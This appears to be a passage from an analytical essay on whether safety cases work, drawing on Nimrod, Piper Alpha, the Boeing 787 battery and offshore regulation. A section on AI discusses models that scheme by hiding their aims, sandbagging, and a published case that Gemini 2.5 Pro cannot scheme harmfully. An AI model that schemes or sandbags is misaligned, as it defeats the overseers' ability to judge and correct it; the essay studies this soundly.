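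The most telling evidence comes from BlackBerry QNX, where Hobbs worked. The company makes an operating system that it certifies for use in cars. It prepared safety cases for this system in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and they satisfied the auditors each time. For the 2018 certification, the engineers instead had to record every doubt they could think of about the system's safety and then try to eliminate it. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, and the company had to ask its certifier for thirteen concessions to cover the problems that would take time to fix.

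One of these problems concerned an automated check of the code, whose results programmers had to publish whenever they put a change out for review. In earlier years the engineers had asked whether programmers were doing this, the programmers had said yes, and a spot check had confirmed it. In 2018 the engineers instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when it hadn't happened. Some programmers then said they did not always publish new results when they resubmitted a change that a reviewer had sent back. This had bothered them for some time, but it had seemed too minor to report.

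Hobbs was describing his employer's work, and QNX had no control group. Another round of ordinary scrutiny might have found some of the twenty problems, and some were trivial. Still, the programmers had known about the skipped checks, and years of asking the more comfortable question had not revealed them. The bias seems real, and it seems to affect safety cases that pass audit. But it is a poor reason to give up on safety cases, because QNX's 2018 document was also a safety case.

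Most defenders of safety cases concede that confirmation bias is a problem. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls it a valid concern and recommends vigorous, sceptical debate. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three safety researchers at York, count it among the credible objections. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms for HSE in the 1990s, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge, a remedy Leveson gives little attention.

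Wilkinson also argues that the objection applies to prescriptive rules, because they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe, and that promise is just as hard to prove. Elsewhere in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors, and that the assessors approach the work in the same way.

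The comparison is fair up to a point. An inspector who counts mine shafts has little room to see what they want to see, but a rule that simple leaves the bias with whoever decided that two shafts were enough. Leveson wants engineers to look for hazards from the start rather than tick more boxes, and a regulator could demand that under either system.

### Checks that could not have found the problem

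Engineers can ask the right question about safety but use a test that can't answer it. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines a safety activity as *probatively blind* if it gives people more confidence than is justified by what they learn from it about real problems. Regulators usually assume that a test which demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger. When that assumption is false, a dangerous system is about as likely to pass as a safe one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), but people treat the pass as strong evidence of safety.

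Their clearest example is the battery of the Boeing 787. In January 2013, one 787 had a battery fire while parked in Boston, and nine days later another had a battery failure in flight and made an emergency landing. In both, a short circuit made one lithium-ion cell overheat, and the heat spread to neighbouring cells. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had tested for this in November 2006. Its engineers drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded that the failure would not spread or start a fire. But they had used a development unit rather than the final design, had not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature, and had not fully reproduced the installation on the aircraft. They properly documented only one such test.

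Three other organisations then built on the result. Thales, which designed the subsystem around the battery, used GS Yuasa's figures in its fault tree. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, reviewed Boeing's. The finished assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. The two failures came within the first 52,000 hours, a rate of one per 26,000 hours and nearly 400,000 times the predicted maximum. All four organisations relied on the same nail test, so their approvals did not strengthen one another as independent approvals would have.

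GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and its inspections rejected fewer than 1%. After the fires, investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. A battery with either defect was as likely to pass the scan as one without, so the scan had a likelihood ratio of 1 for both.

People can also misread the result of a good test. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to find out whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The pressure rose again, which meant the cement was not holding. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", in which fluid around the pipe was supposedly squeezing it, then ran a different test on a smaller pipe and counted that as a pass. Better instruments would not have helped, because the crew had already decided which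 results to believe. The well blew out and eleven people died.

None of this happened because of safety cases in particular. American regulators certified the 787 against detailed requirements, and the accident investigators' report on the Boston fire uses the word "compliance" 58 times and "risk" 18 times. Defenders of safety cases can argue that a proper one would have helped. The investigators found that the battery analysis rested on an unstated assumption that overheating would not spread from cell to cell. In a Claims-Arguments-Evidence diagram, someone would have had to write that assumption down as a side-claim, along with another claim that the unit with the nail in it was like the battery on the aircraft.

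That reply works better for the nail test than for the scanner, because a reviewer would still have had to think of asking about the scanner's resolution. Reviewers who already believe in a system seldom think of such questions. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, and none had ever overheated in this way.

Rae and Alexander studied only four well-documented disasters, all in hindsight, and they present their list of causes as tentative hypotheses. They cannot say how common it is for organisations that have had no accident to rely on checks that cannot detect problems. Even so, the replies answer the objection about false assurance less well than the one about confirmation bias. Changing the question a safety case asks does not fix an ineffective check, and readers cannot easily notice the fault because the report may describe that check in the same words as an effective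 one.

### The document as ceremony

Several sociologists and safety researchers think organisations often write safety documents for reasons other than finding out whether their systems are safe. Leveson partly shares this view. In her testimony after Deepwater Horizon, published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that the system is safe and little time making it safe. She gives the Nimrod as an example.

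The best-known name for such documents, *fantasy documents*, comes from the sociologist Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999). A fantasy document is a plan for a disaster that nobody has enough experience or knowledge to plan for. Clarke's examples include plans to clean up a huge oil spill at sea and to protect the American population in a nuclear war. An organisation that wants to ship oil has to show that it could cope with the worst spill, so it writes a plan whether or not it could cope. The planners needn't be lying. They make the task look manageable, often to themselves as well, by treating it as a larger version of something familiar.

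If Clarke is right, fantasy documents should be most common where people have the least experience. An oil platform operator can draw on decades of records about leaking valves, but an AI developer has no records of attacks that nobody has invented yet. For those attacks, the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues relies partly on an emergency plan for taking the model offline, which is the kind of document Clarke had in mind.

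In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained how auditors end up checking paperwork. They can rarely inspect an activity directly, so they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling it, and the organisation learns to build systems that produce clear records. Sometimes the records stop reflecting the work, and the audit reassures people regardless of the state of the work. In other cases, people change the work itself and do whatever they will be able to document.

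*Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019) describes something like the takeover on railway signalling projects. A safety case should summarise the safety work, but Weits and Stanghellini write that its planned contents often determine which work people do and when. Checks then pile up in the frantic weeks before a deadline, and work that nobody has asked for may not get done. After approval, any significant change requires another round of assessment, so the easiest course is to change nothing. In one of their examples, a minor error in calculating distances meant that signallers could cancel a route by hand only when they knew that no train was approaching it or that any approaching train had stopped. The restriction stayed in place for a long time because the people responsible decided not to update the system. Weits and Stanghellini admit to simplifying and exaggerating,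 so the paper explains how an approved safety case can preserve a known fault, but not how often this happens.

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Andrew Rae and David Provan offer a reason why such habits last. *Safety work* is what an organisation does in the name of safety, and the *safety of work* is how well it protects people from harm. Managers can easily see safety work but can hardly see the safety of work, since most days pass without an accident anyway. Safety work also reassures customers and satisfies regulators, so an organisation has reasons to continue it even if it prevents nothing. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Rae go further in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022), where they examine how written safety documents can reduce safety. The simplest way, as the title suggests, is that people write down how they will manage a hazard and then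 treat it as managed.

Rae and Alexander describe a case in which people seem to have lost knowledge they already had by doing paperwork. In February 2009 the Australian government announced subsidies for home insulation. That month, industry representatives warned officials that workers could be electrocuted while fitting foil insulation and told them about deaths in New Zealand. The officials held risk workshops, hired consultants and finished a risk register in April that left out workplace safety. The consultants later said they had only run the process, and each group said the other had been the experts on the risks. Four people died on the programme's projects, two of them by electrocution after installers used metal staples on foil. A risk register contains much less than a safety case, and an explicit argument might have helped here, because someone would have had to give evidence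 that the list of risks was complete.

The usual reply is that these criticisms describe bad practice, which is partly true. Habli and colleagues reject the premise that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. Weits and Stanghellini themselves say that, in their experience, people closely involved in signalling projects write the safety cases. HSE made many offshore operators commit to major improvements before it accepted their cases, which suggests that its review was more than a formality. Prescriptive regimes are also open to the paperwork criticism, as the Boeing 787 shows.

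If defenders dismiss every useless safety case as bad practice, their claim that good ones work doesn't help a reader who can't tell which kind they have. Critics aren't alone in complaining about the bad kind, since Kelly, one of the method's founders, was complaining about safety-case "shelf-ware" in 2008, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case is always at risk of becoming a ritual when an organisation needs the document in order to operate. The stronger claim, that safety cases are *mostly* ritual, needs figures on how common ritual is, but its supporters argue largely from disasters and anecdotes.

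### When the honest answer would be no

Ryan Greenblatt made the AI version of the complaint in a January 2025 post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. A high-assurance safety case would be a thorough, checkable argument that a very powerful AI is highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. "Short timelines" means that AI able to automate AI research arrives within a few years.

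To make the case, a company would have to show that its security could keep even a determined state from stealing the model, and that the model was not scheming, which means hiding its real aims until it could act on them. Greenblatt doubts that companies can show either in time, even with help from earlier AI systems. A company that could not make the case would have to stop, and Greenblatt thinks it unlikely to do so on its own while its competitors carried on.

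Greenblatt also thinks that asking for safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. For example, suppose a company's safety staff privately put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and everyone knows the company will go ahead regardless. The staff can say 5% if managers ask for an estimate, but if managers ask for an argument that the risk is acceptable, the staff have to understate the risk, stretch the meaning of "acceptable" or refuse the job. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* answers that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, wanted to rename the safety case a "risk case".

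The engineers Leveson criticizes lean towards one answer but could accept the other, whereas the company Greenblatt describes cannot act on the other answer at all. Rae and Alexander found signs of the same pressure in industry, where people look less hard for problems that they have no time or money to fix. Foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its last flight in 2003. Before any analysis of the strike had started, managers officially shared their belief that it was not a safety issue.

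The reply about bad practice doesn't answer this argument, because Greenblatt predicts that good practice won't be achievable. A better reply is that a failed safety case is useful. If a company tries to make the case and reports that it can't, outsiders learn something important, and a government could act on it. That depends on somebody being able to reject the case, or at least to publish the gap. Prescriptive rules might work better here, because a company would find it harder to explain away a failure to meet a fixed security standard.

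The argument also applies only to very powerful systems and very low levels of risk. A developer can still argue that a weaker model is unable to help a novice hack a power station. Within those limits the argument holds, but it is a forecast. It would be wrong if security and alignment research moved faster than Greenblatt expected, or if a law or an agreement among companies made it easier to stop.

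### What the critics should expect to find

Researchers could test Leveson's claim by taking a system with known faults, randomly assigning engineers to argue either that it is safe or that it is unsafe, and counting the faults each group finds. If Leveson is right, the engineers arguing that it is unsafe should find clearly more. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because people told to find danger will report some that isn't there. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on safety cases, although a few dozen engineers and a few days might be enough.

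To detect probative blindness, Rae and Alexander suggest looking at organisations that have not had an accident and asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operation. Blind activities should hardly ever do so, but good checks on a safe system would change little either. If engineers rightly think a system is 99% likely to be safe, and it passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 9.5, their confidence rises to about 99.9% and they carry on as before. Planting faults would show which explanation is right. If somebody had put a few batteries with known debris into GS Yuasa's inspection line, the scanner would have passed them all, and the company could have learned years before the fires that the scanner missed such debris.

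If safety cases are mostly ritual, we would expect hazard analyses to be dated close to the submission deadline and long after the design was fixed. We would also expect known faults to go unfixed for longer once a regulator has accepted the case, and plant operators to be unable to name the limits it sets for them. An inspector could check all of this at a sample of sites. If hazard analyses regularly changed designs, it would be hard to argue that safety cases were mostly ritual.

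If Greenblatt is right, companies that cannot make a high-assurance case will go ahead anyway, and their published arguments will sound more confident than their staff are. An outside body could check the second prediction by asking a company's safety researchers for anonymous risk estimates shortly before the company publishes its own.

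## The view that safety cases show and build an organisation's commitment to safety

Some supporters of safety cases care more about how writing one affects the organisation than about what a reader can conclude from the finished document. They make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: people who write a safety case learn about their own hazards, a company that submits or publishes one has to answer for what it wrote, and a company that accepts the expense shows that it cares about safety.

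British officials have often expressed this view. In the 1990s rail operators had to submit safety cases that demonstrated their "capability and commitment" to safety, according to a history of railway safety by ORR, the rail regulator. Allison (1995), then chief executive of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, described the new offshore regime as resting on flexible goal-setting law and a stronger safety culture.

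### Why Cullen wanted operators to write their own

Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha described the safety case as primarily a way for each company to assure itself that its operations were safe. A minister told Parliament that the Department of Energy had regularly inspected the platform, found deficiencies, and successfully prosecuted Occidental, the company that ran it, over some of them (Hansard, 1990). But senior managers were too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and the inspectors paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. More inspections of the same kind would probably have found more faults without making the managers any less satisfied.

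Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, explained how regulators can make this worse. An official committee had warned in 1979 that strongly interventionist licensing tends to shift responsibility away from the operator, and Cullen thought over-detailed rules could also weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. If an inspector approves every valve, managers may stop asking whether the valves are safe, and they can cite the approval after an accident. That excuse is much weaker when the company itself argued that the valves were safe enough.

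Piper Alpha's water sprays show how a company can follow a rule without asking whether it works. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) reports that the regulations required spray over the whole production deck. The pumps could lift only a limited amount of seawater to the deck, so covering all of it required fine nozzles, which corrosion kept blocking. Each inspection dealt with the blocked nozzles, but others were blocked by the next. Only a few areas needed drenching, so an operator that had to work out its own fire protection could have concentrated the water there.

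Zotov thinks effective sprays could have stopped the first fire early, but this is doubtful because the fire pumps were on manual start that night and nobody managed to start them. The example still supports Cullen's point about responsibility, because Occidental could comply with the rule by repeatedly clearing nozzles that would soon block again.

### Who does the learning

The best evidence that companies learn from writing safety cases comes from HSE's 1995 evaluation. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 offshore companies. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". Nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report, so the shock of the disaster and the inquiry may have caused much of the change.

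The same researchers surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, who seem to have learned less. Almost a quarter thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to companies, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote them, which was the idea Cullen had wanted to get rid of. Even so, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. Their confidence may have been justified, but most had not gained it by working through the hazards themselves, since few had taken an active part in preparing a safety case.

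Managers also told the researchers that they often hired outside contractors for the numerical risk assessment, mainly because they lacked the expertise or staff. Ships and Oil's *Practical safety case development*, a page by practitioners, describes rig owners who hire an expert firm to produce the whole document. Many of the crew then know about it only if they have access to the manager's office, where it sits on a shelf as the manager's "licence to drill". The consultants, who may have learned a great deal about the rig, then leave.

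For this reason Haddon-Cave (2017), in a speech to the nuclear industry, asked for safety cases that are "home-grown" and help people think. The learning claim is plausible when the people who run a plant analyse it themselves, even if nobody else reads the result. It doesn't support the use of safety cases that a company buys.

### Being held to what the company wrote

Under British law, an offshore company writes its own safety case and commits an offence if it departs from the accepted version. Cullen therefore called the regime "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

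A company in that position has a reason to promise as little as possible. If it promises to test an alarm every week, it breaks the law when it misses a week, but if it promises a test every three months, it can legally go eleven weeks without one. Someone therefore has to press the company to promise more, and Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, argues that the general duty to make risks ALARP gives regulators the power to do so. They can reject a procedure that falls short of good practice even when no specific rule forbids it. The company also cannot defend itself by saying that it carried out a hazard analysis if a reasonable operator would have found the hazard it missed.

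Somebody also has to check that the company keeps its promises. Hopkins, an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, wants inspectors to take the safety case to the site and find out whether each control in it is in place and working. These inspectors must be able to argue with a company's risk managers as equals, and governments would have to pay them much more than they usually do.

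Some regulators have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concern about responsibility. After Deepwater Horizon, the director of the American offshore regulator said his agency would do very few audits of companies' new safety management systems, so that companies would not rely on the government. Hopkins thinks a safety case regime cannot succeed with so few audits. Cullen's own recommendations support Hopkins, because he wanted both operators to write the safety cases and a regulator to accept or reject them.

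If a company publishes its safety case, outsiders can also hold it to account. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, and six outside reviewers examined it with little help from the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) says that publication made the review possible and calls safety cases "accountability instruments". But the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument when it decided to deploy the model or had written it only as research. If it was only research, the company could accept every criticism and change nothing about the model. An AI company's voluntary public commitment to write safety cases has a similar weakness, because the company can rewrite the commitment.

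### When the cost is a signal

The claim that a costly safety case shows commitment needs a theory of why cost would be evidence of commitment. The standard theory comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. Education can then reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier.

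*Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version with simple numbers. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting *y* units costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2, and it raises the pay of either group by 1. The more productive workers therefore get the education if *y*/2 is less than 1, and the less productive workers go without it if *y* is more than 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If *y* is 1.5, for example, the education would cost a more productive worker 0.75 and a less productive worker 1.5.

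A safety case can work in the same way. Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth 10 to a company. Passing a strict review costs a careful company 4, because it already has the maintenance records and has fixed most of the faults. It costs a careless company 12, because reviewers keep sending it back to do the missing work. If the review is weak, the careless company can pass for 5, with a well-written document and a few repairs.

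| | Careful company gains | Careless company gains | Who submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Only the careful company |
| Weak review | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Both |

If half of all companies are careful, a reader who sees a case accepted under strict review can be certain that the company that wrote it is careful. Under weak review the probability stays at 50%, so the reader learns nothing from the acceptance, although a careful company spends as much on its case as it would under strict review.

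Companies' total spending is therefore a poor guide to how much they care about safety. HSE estimated that the offshore regulations had led the industry to spend between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. That spending signals commitment only if a careless operator would have had to spend much more to get its safety case accepted.

The size of the reward also affects whether a careless company submits. If being believed were worth 20, the careless company would submit even under strict review, because it would spend 12 and come out 8 ahead. Permission to run an oil platform or release a leading AI model may be worth far more than any document costs to write, in which case the expense would not keep careless companies out.

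A real chance of refusal can deter careless companies from submitting a safety case. Suppose writing one costs a careless company 4, which it can't recover if reviewers refuse the case. If approval is worth 10, the chance of refusal must be above 60% to deter the company. If approval is worth 100, the chance must be above 96%. No review is likely to be that reliable, but a penalty for failing would help. If a refused company also lost 100, perhaps because it had to shut a working platform, a 48% chance of refusal would be enough.

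So a safety case works as a signal only if bad cases have a serious chance of being refused, which is also what makes acceptance good evidence. Refusals need not be frequent. HSE argued that companies assessed their hazards more thoroughly because they knew its inspectors would probe the result, and that this effect might be at least as large as that of the changes inspectors asked for. HSE couldn't measure the effect, but its argument makes sense if companies believed it would refuse a bad case.

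Spence's model fits a company that can choose whether to submit a safety case. Every offshore operator has to submit one by law, so doing so shows nothing about how much the operator cares about safety. Outsiders can learn more from what a company does beyond what the law requires.

Signalling can also waste money. The economist David Autor, in lecture notes on Spence's paper, points out that people may pay to reveal information even when it is worth less to society than it costs to convey. A safety case that served only as a signal would be wasteful in this way, since the careful company would spend 4 without making anything safer. Supporters can reply that much of the money goes on studying hazards and fixing them. That is a good answer, but it means the expense is justified by what the company learns and repairs, and the signal is a by-product.

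### Careful companies with dangerous systems

Even if a safety case proves that a company is careful, its system may still be dangerous, especially when nobody understands the hazard well. In the early 1950s the British manufacturer de Havilland tested the strength of a section of fuselage from the Comet, the first jet airliner in service, by pumping it up to about twice its working pressure. Engineers then put the same section through about 18,000 cycles of pressure before it failed. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights. The strength test had made the metal around the test section's windows more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that airlines were flying. More commitment to safety would not have helped much, because the engineers had little reason to suspect that the first test had made the second unreliable. An AI developer that sincerely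 wants to catch sandbagging is in a similar position if nobody knows a reliable way to do it.

A company can also put its effort into the document rather than the practice. If outsiders judge it by its paperwork, it gains more from hiring a good writer than from adding a maintenance crew. French railway companies need the national safety authority's approval for their safety management systems. Yet when SNCF, the state railway, reviewed its safety policies in depth after serious accidents, it found top-down management with a strong focus on compliance and too little attention to people, although it had worked on human factors for more than 20 years. SNCF safety staff and other industry authors describe the review in a chapter of Gilbert, Journé and colleagues' *Safety Cultures, Safety Models* (2018). In the same chapter, the French electricity company EDF takes the view that safety culture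 "cannot be decreed".

The Nimrod also had a safety case, and *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) lists a failure of leadership and culture among the deeper causes of its loss. Lord Cullen seems to agree that regulation cannot ensure safety by itself. *Lord Cullen to discuss offshore safety progress* (Energy Voice, 2013) quotes him as saying that Piper Alpha had changed the framework for managing safety, but that achieving safety was "critically dependent" on leadership and a motivated workforce.

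### Whether culture counts as evidence

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants look at the organisation behind the product because they cannot rely on tests of the product alone. European rules require a company that designs airliners to hold a separate approval as a design organisation, and British nuclear licensing similarly covers the operator. This practice is a reply to the reasonable objection that staff attitudes are irrelevant to whether a reactor is safe.

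R.J. Cullen (2009) explains in *Safety Culture; Cornerstone of the Nuclear Safety Case* that a nuclear safety case relies on the organisation's people to maintain the equipment and follow the procedures. (This Cullen worked for an engineering consultancy and is not the judge.) Those who write the case usually assume that people will do so, often without stating it. For example, if a team looking for hazards asks a plant operator how the crew does a job, and the operator describes how the crew *ought* to do it, the team may dismiss a hazard that is present every day.

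An invented example shows how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year. If staff test the relief valve on schedule, it fails one time in 1,000, and an attentive operator misses the alarm one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, they happen together and cause an accident once in 100,000 years. In a plant where people skip tests and ignore alarms, the valve might fail one time in 50 and the operator might miss the alarm one time in five, which gives an accident every 250 years. With the same equipment and the same safety case, the risk is 400 times higher, because bad culture can weaken every safeguard at once.

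Culture counts as evidence of safety, but a safety case is often a poor source of evidence about culture. A reader who trusts the analysis because the company seems careful, and thinks the company is careful because the analysis reads well, is reasoning in a circle. Approval of an organisation is not quite evidence of its culture, since a company can have qualified staff and sound procedures and still cut corners. Hopkins notes that safety case regulations don't yet cover many of the organisational causes of major accidents, and thinks the next regulations should.

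Records from the plant are harder to fake than a statement of values. R.J. Cullen points out that reliability figures collected at a plant over many years partly reflect how its staff behave, whereas a manufacturer's figures assume that staff use and maintain the equipment correctly. An inspector judging the culture at the plant with the tank would learn more from how many valve tests the staff skipped last year than from the chapter on safety policy.

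## Whether reviewers catch bad safety cases in hazardous industries

An accepted safety case means little unless reviewers usually notice the bad ones, and few people have studied whether they do. In the best-documented failure, everyone who was supposed to check the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft let it through.

### How the Nimrod safety case got through

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, finished refuelling in mid-air over Helmand, Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning, and six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the loss for the Secretary of State for Defence and found that the crew could not have controlled the fire because they could not reach it.

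In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and entered a compartment containing a very hot air duct. If so, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning system that drew on it in about 1979, and making the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Replacing worn parts would not have removed this hazard, but searching the design for places where fuel could meet heat might well have found it.

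The safety case was supposed to be that search. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005.

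When BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was both. For many of the open hazards, BAE's reports contained only a vague recommendation for further work. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

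A careful reading of the reports would probably have exposed this. But the ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge, had not read the reports carefully, and had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team also signed it off, and later rated the outstanding hazards itself, classing H73 as tolerable.

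People who worked on Nimrods could have corrected several plain errors of fact in the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that the ministry set up after the Review, describes these errors in its manual on air safety cases. The Nimrod safety case relied on fire detection and suppression in the compartment, which had neither. It assumed that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet was already having about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. Aircrew and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, where Nimrods were based, did not know that the safety case existed.

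Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that will treat a safety case as a record of what they already know and have little reason to read it closely. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the Nimrod flew without permanent refuelling equipment for its first 20 years or so, and those years showed little about the danger of refuelling it. The record also included a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

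The Haddon-Cave Report into the loss of Nimrod XV230 concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Two organisations approved BAE Systems' work, but one of them, QinetiQ, would have signed whatever the reports contained, since the people who signed had not read them. Its signature was therefore no evidence that the work was sound (a likelihood ratio of 1). In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

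We know this much about the Nimrod because it crashed, so it can't show how often reviewers elsewhere sign documents without reading them. Unlike an oil platform's safety case, the Nimrod's never had to satisfy a regulator outside the ministry that flew the aircraft. The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority, according to a statement headed *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

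Independence alone would not have been enough, though. The Military Aviation Authority's manual quotes evidence that Major Holden, a former inspector of railways, gave to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Holden said that audits tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground. Auditors seldom asked whether the accepted safety case was adequate.

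### Two readers and 45 fallacies

Even reviewers who read a safety case can miss much of what is wrong with it. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues describe how two of them independently read three real safety cases and marked all the reasoning they thought faulty.

They began with eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the whole of European airspace. The third was for a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation, on the grounds that the formation was stable enough to keep the store safe for at least ten million years. To keep the work manageable, the readers looked only at the parts of the two aviation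 cases that used Goal Structuring Notation, nine pages of one and two of the other. They then compared notes and agreed on 45 fallacies.

| Kind of fallacy | Aircraft separation | Waste store | Whole airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that don't support the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Leaving out key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
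| Generalising from too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Assuming the whole is safe because its parts are | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29** | **2** | **14** |

The separation case contained a typical example of reasons that don't support the claim. The claim was that the design for training flight crews was valid, but three of the four reasons for it showed only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which could be true of a useless course. In the whole-airspace study, one argument went from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole, but left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

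Greenwell and colleagues judged only the arguments, so their findings don't show that the systems were dangerous. The training may have been excellent, but the argument for its validity was much weaker than the diagram suggested.

The two readers mostly found different fallacies. One found 27 of the 45 and the other found 26, but only 8 were on both lists. This is partly because the separation case used one bad inference 15 times, and one reader marked the first few and then ignored the rest. If we count that inference once, there are 31 fallacies, and both readers found only 5 of them. Both thought the waste case was the most convincing of the three, and one found nothing wrong with it.

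This is a very small study, and neither reader had to be an expert on air traffic or geology. Professional reviewers with months to spend might do much better. They would also need to check claims against the actual system, which these readers could not do. The Nimrod safety case described a fire suppression system that did not exist, and an argument that relied on it could have been logical. To catch the error, a reviewer had to know what was in the compartment or go and look.

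Few people are well placed to do both jobs. Kelly warned in a 2008 article, summarised by the Military Aviation Authority, that organisations recognise the skill needed to write a safety case but often overlook the skill needed to criticise one. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues add in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that reviewing the arguments takes a lot of labour and expensive expertise, and suggest that software could help. Software might detect a circular argument, but it would have had no more information than the two readers about what was in the Nimrod's compartment.

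### What regulators refuse

Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA, 2026), publishes unusually clear figures on its decisions. Oil and gas companies in Commonwealth waters cannot begin work until NOPSEMA has accepted the required documents. In 2025 it accepted 86% of the 14 new safety cases it assessed and 82% of the 99 revisions, which means it refused 20 out of 113, or 18%. In the first nine months of 2024, it refused 7 out of 57, or 12%.

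These figures probably understate how often operators submit deficient safety cases. NOPSEMA counts conditional acceptances as acceptances and leaves out submissions that end in recall or cancellation. An operator that recalled its submission because it expected a refusal would not appear in the rate.

Once NOPSEMA has accepted a safety case, it seldom reopens it on its own initiative. Between January 2017 and March 2026, NOPSEMA completed 825 assessments of new and revised safety cases. In that time it asked for a revised case 11 times and gave notice three times that it intended to withdraw its acceptance. It more often dealt with problems on working installations directly, for instance by issuing 86 improvement notices on health and safety. Under rules that the Australian Government (2024) remade, operators must still revise each safety case every five years, even if they have already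 revised it in between, and after losing or removing a control that the case identifies as critical to safety.

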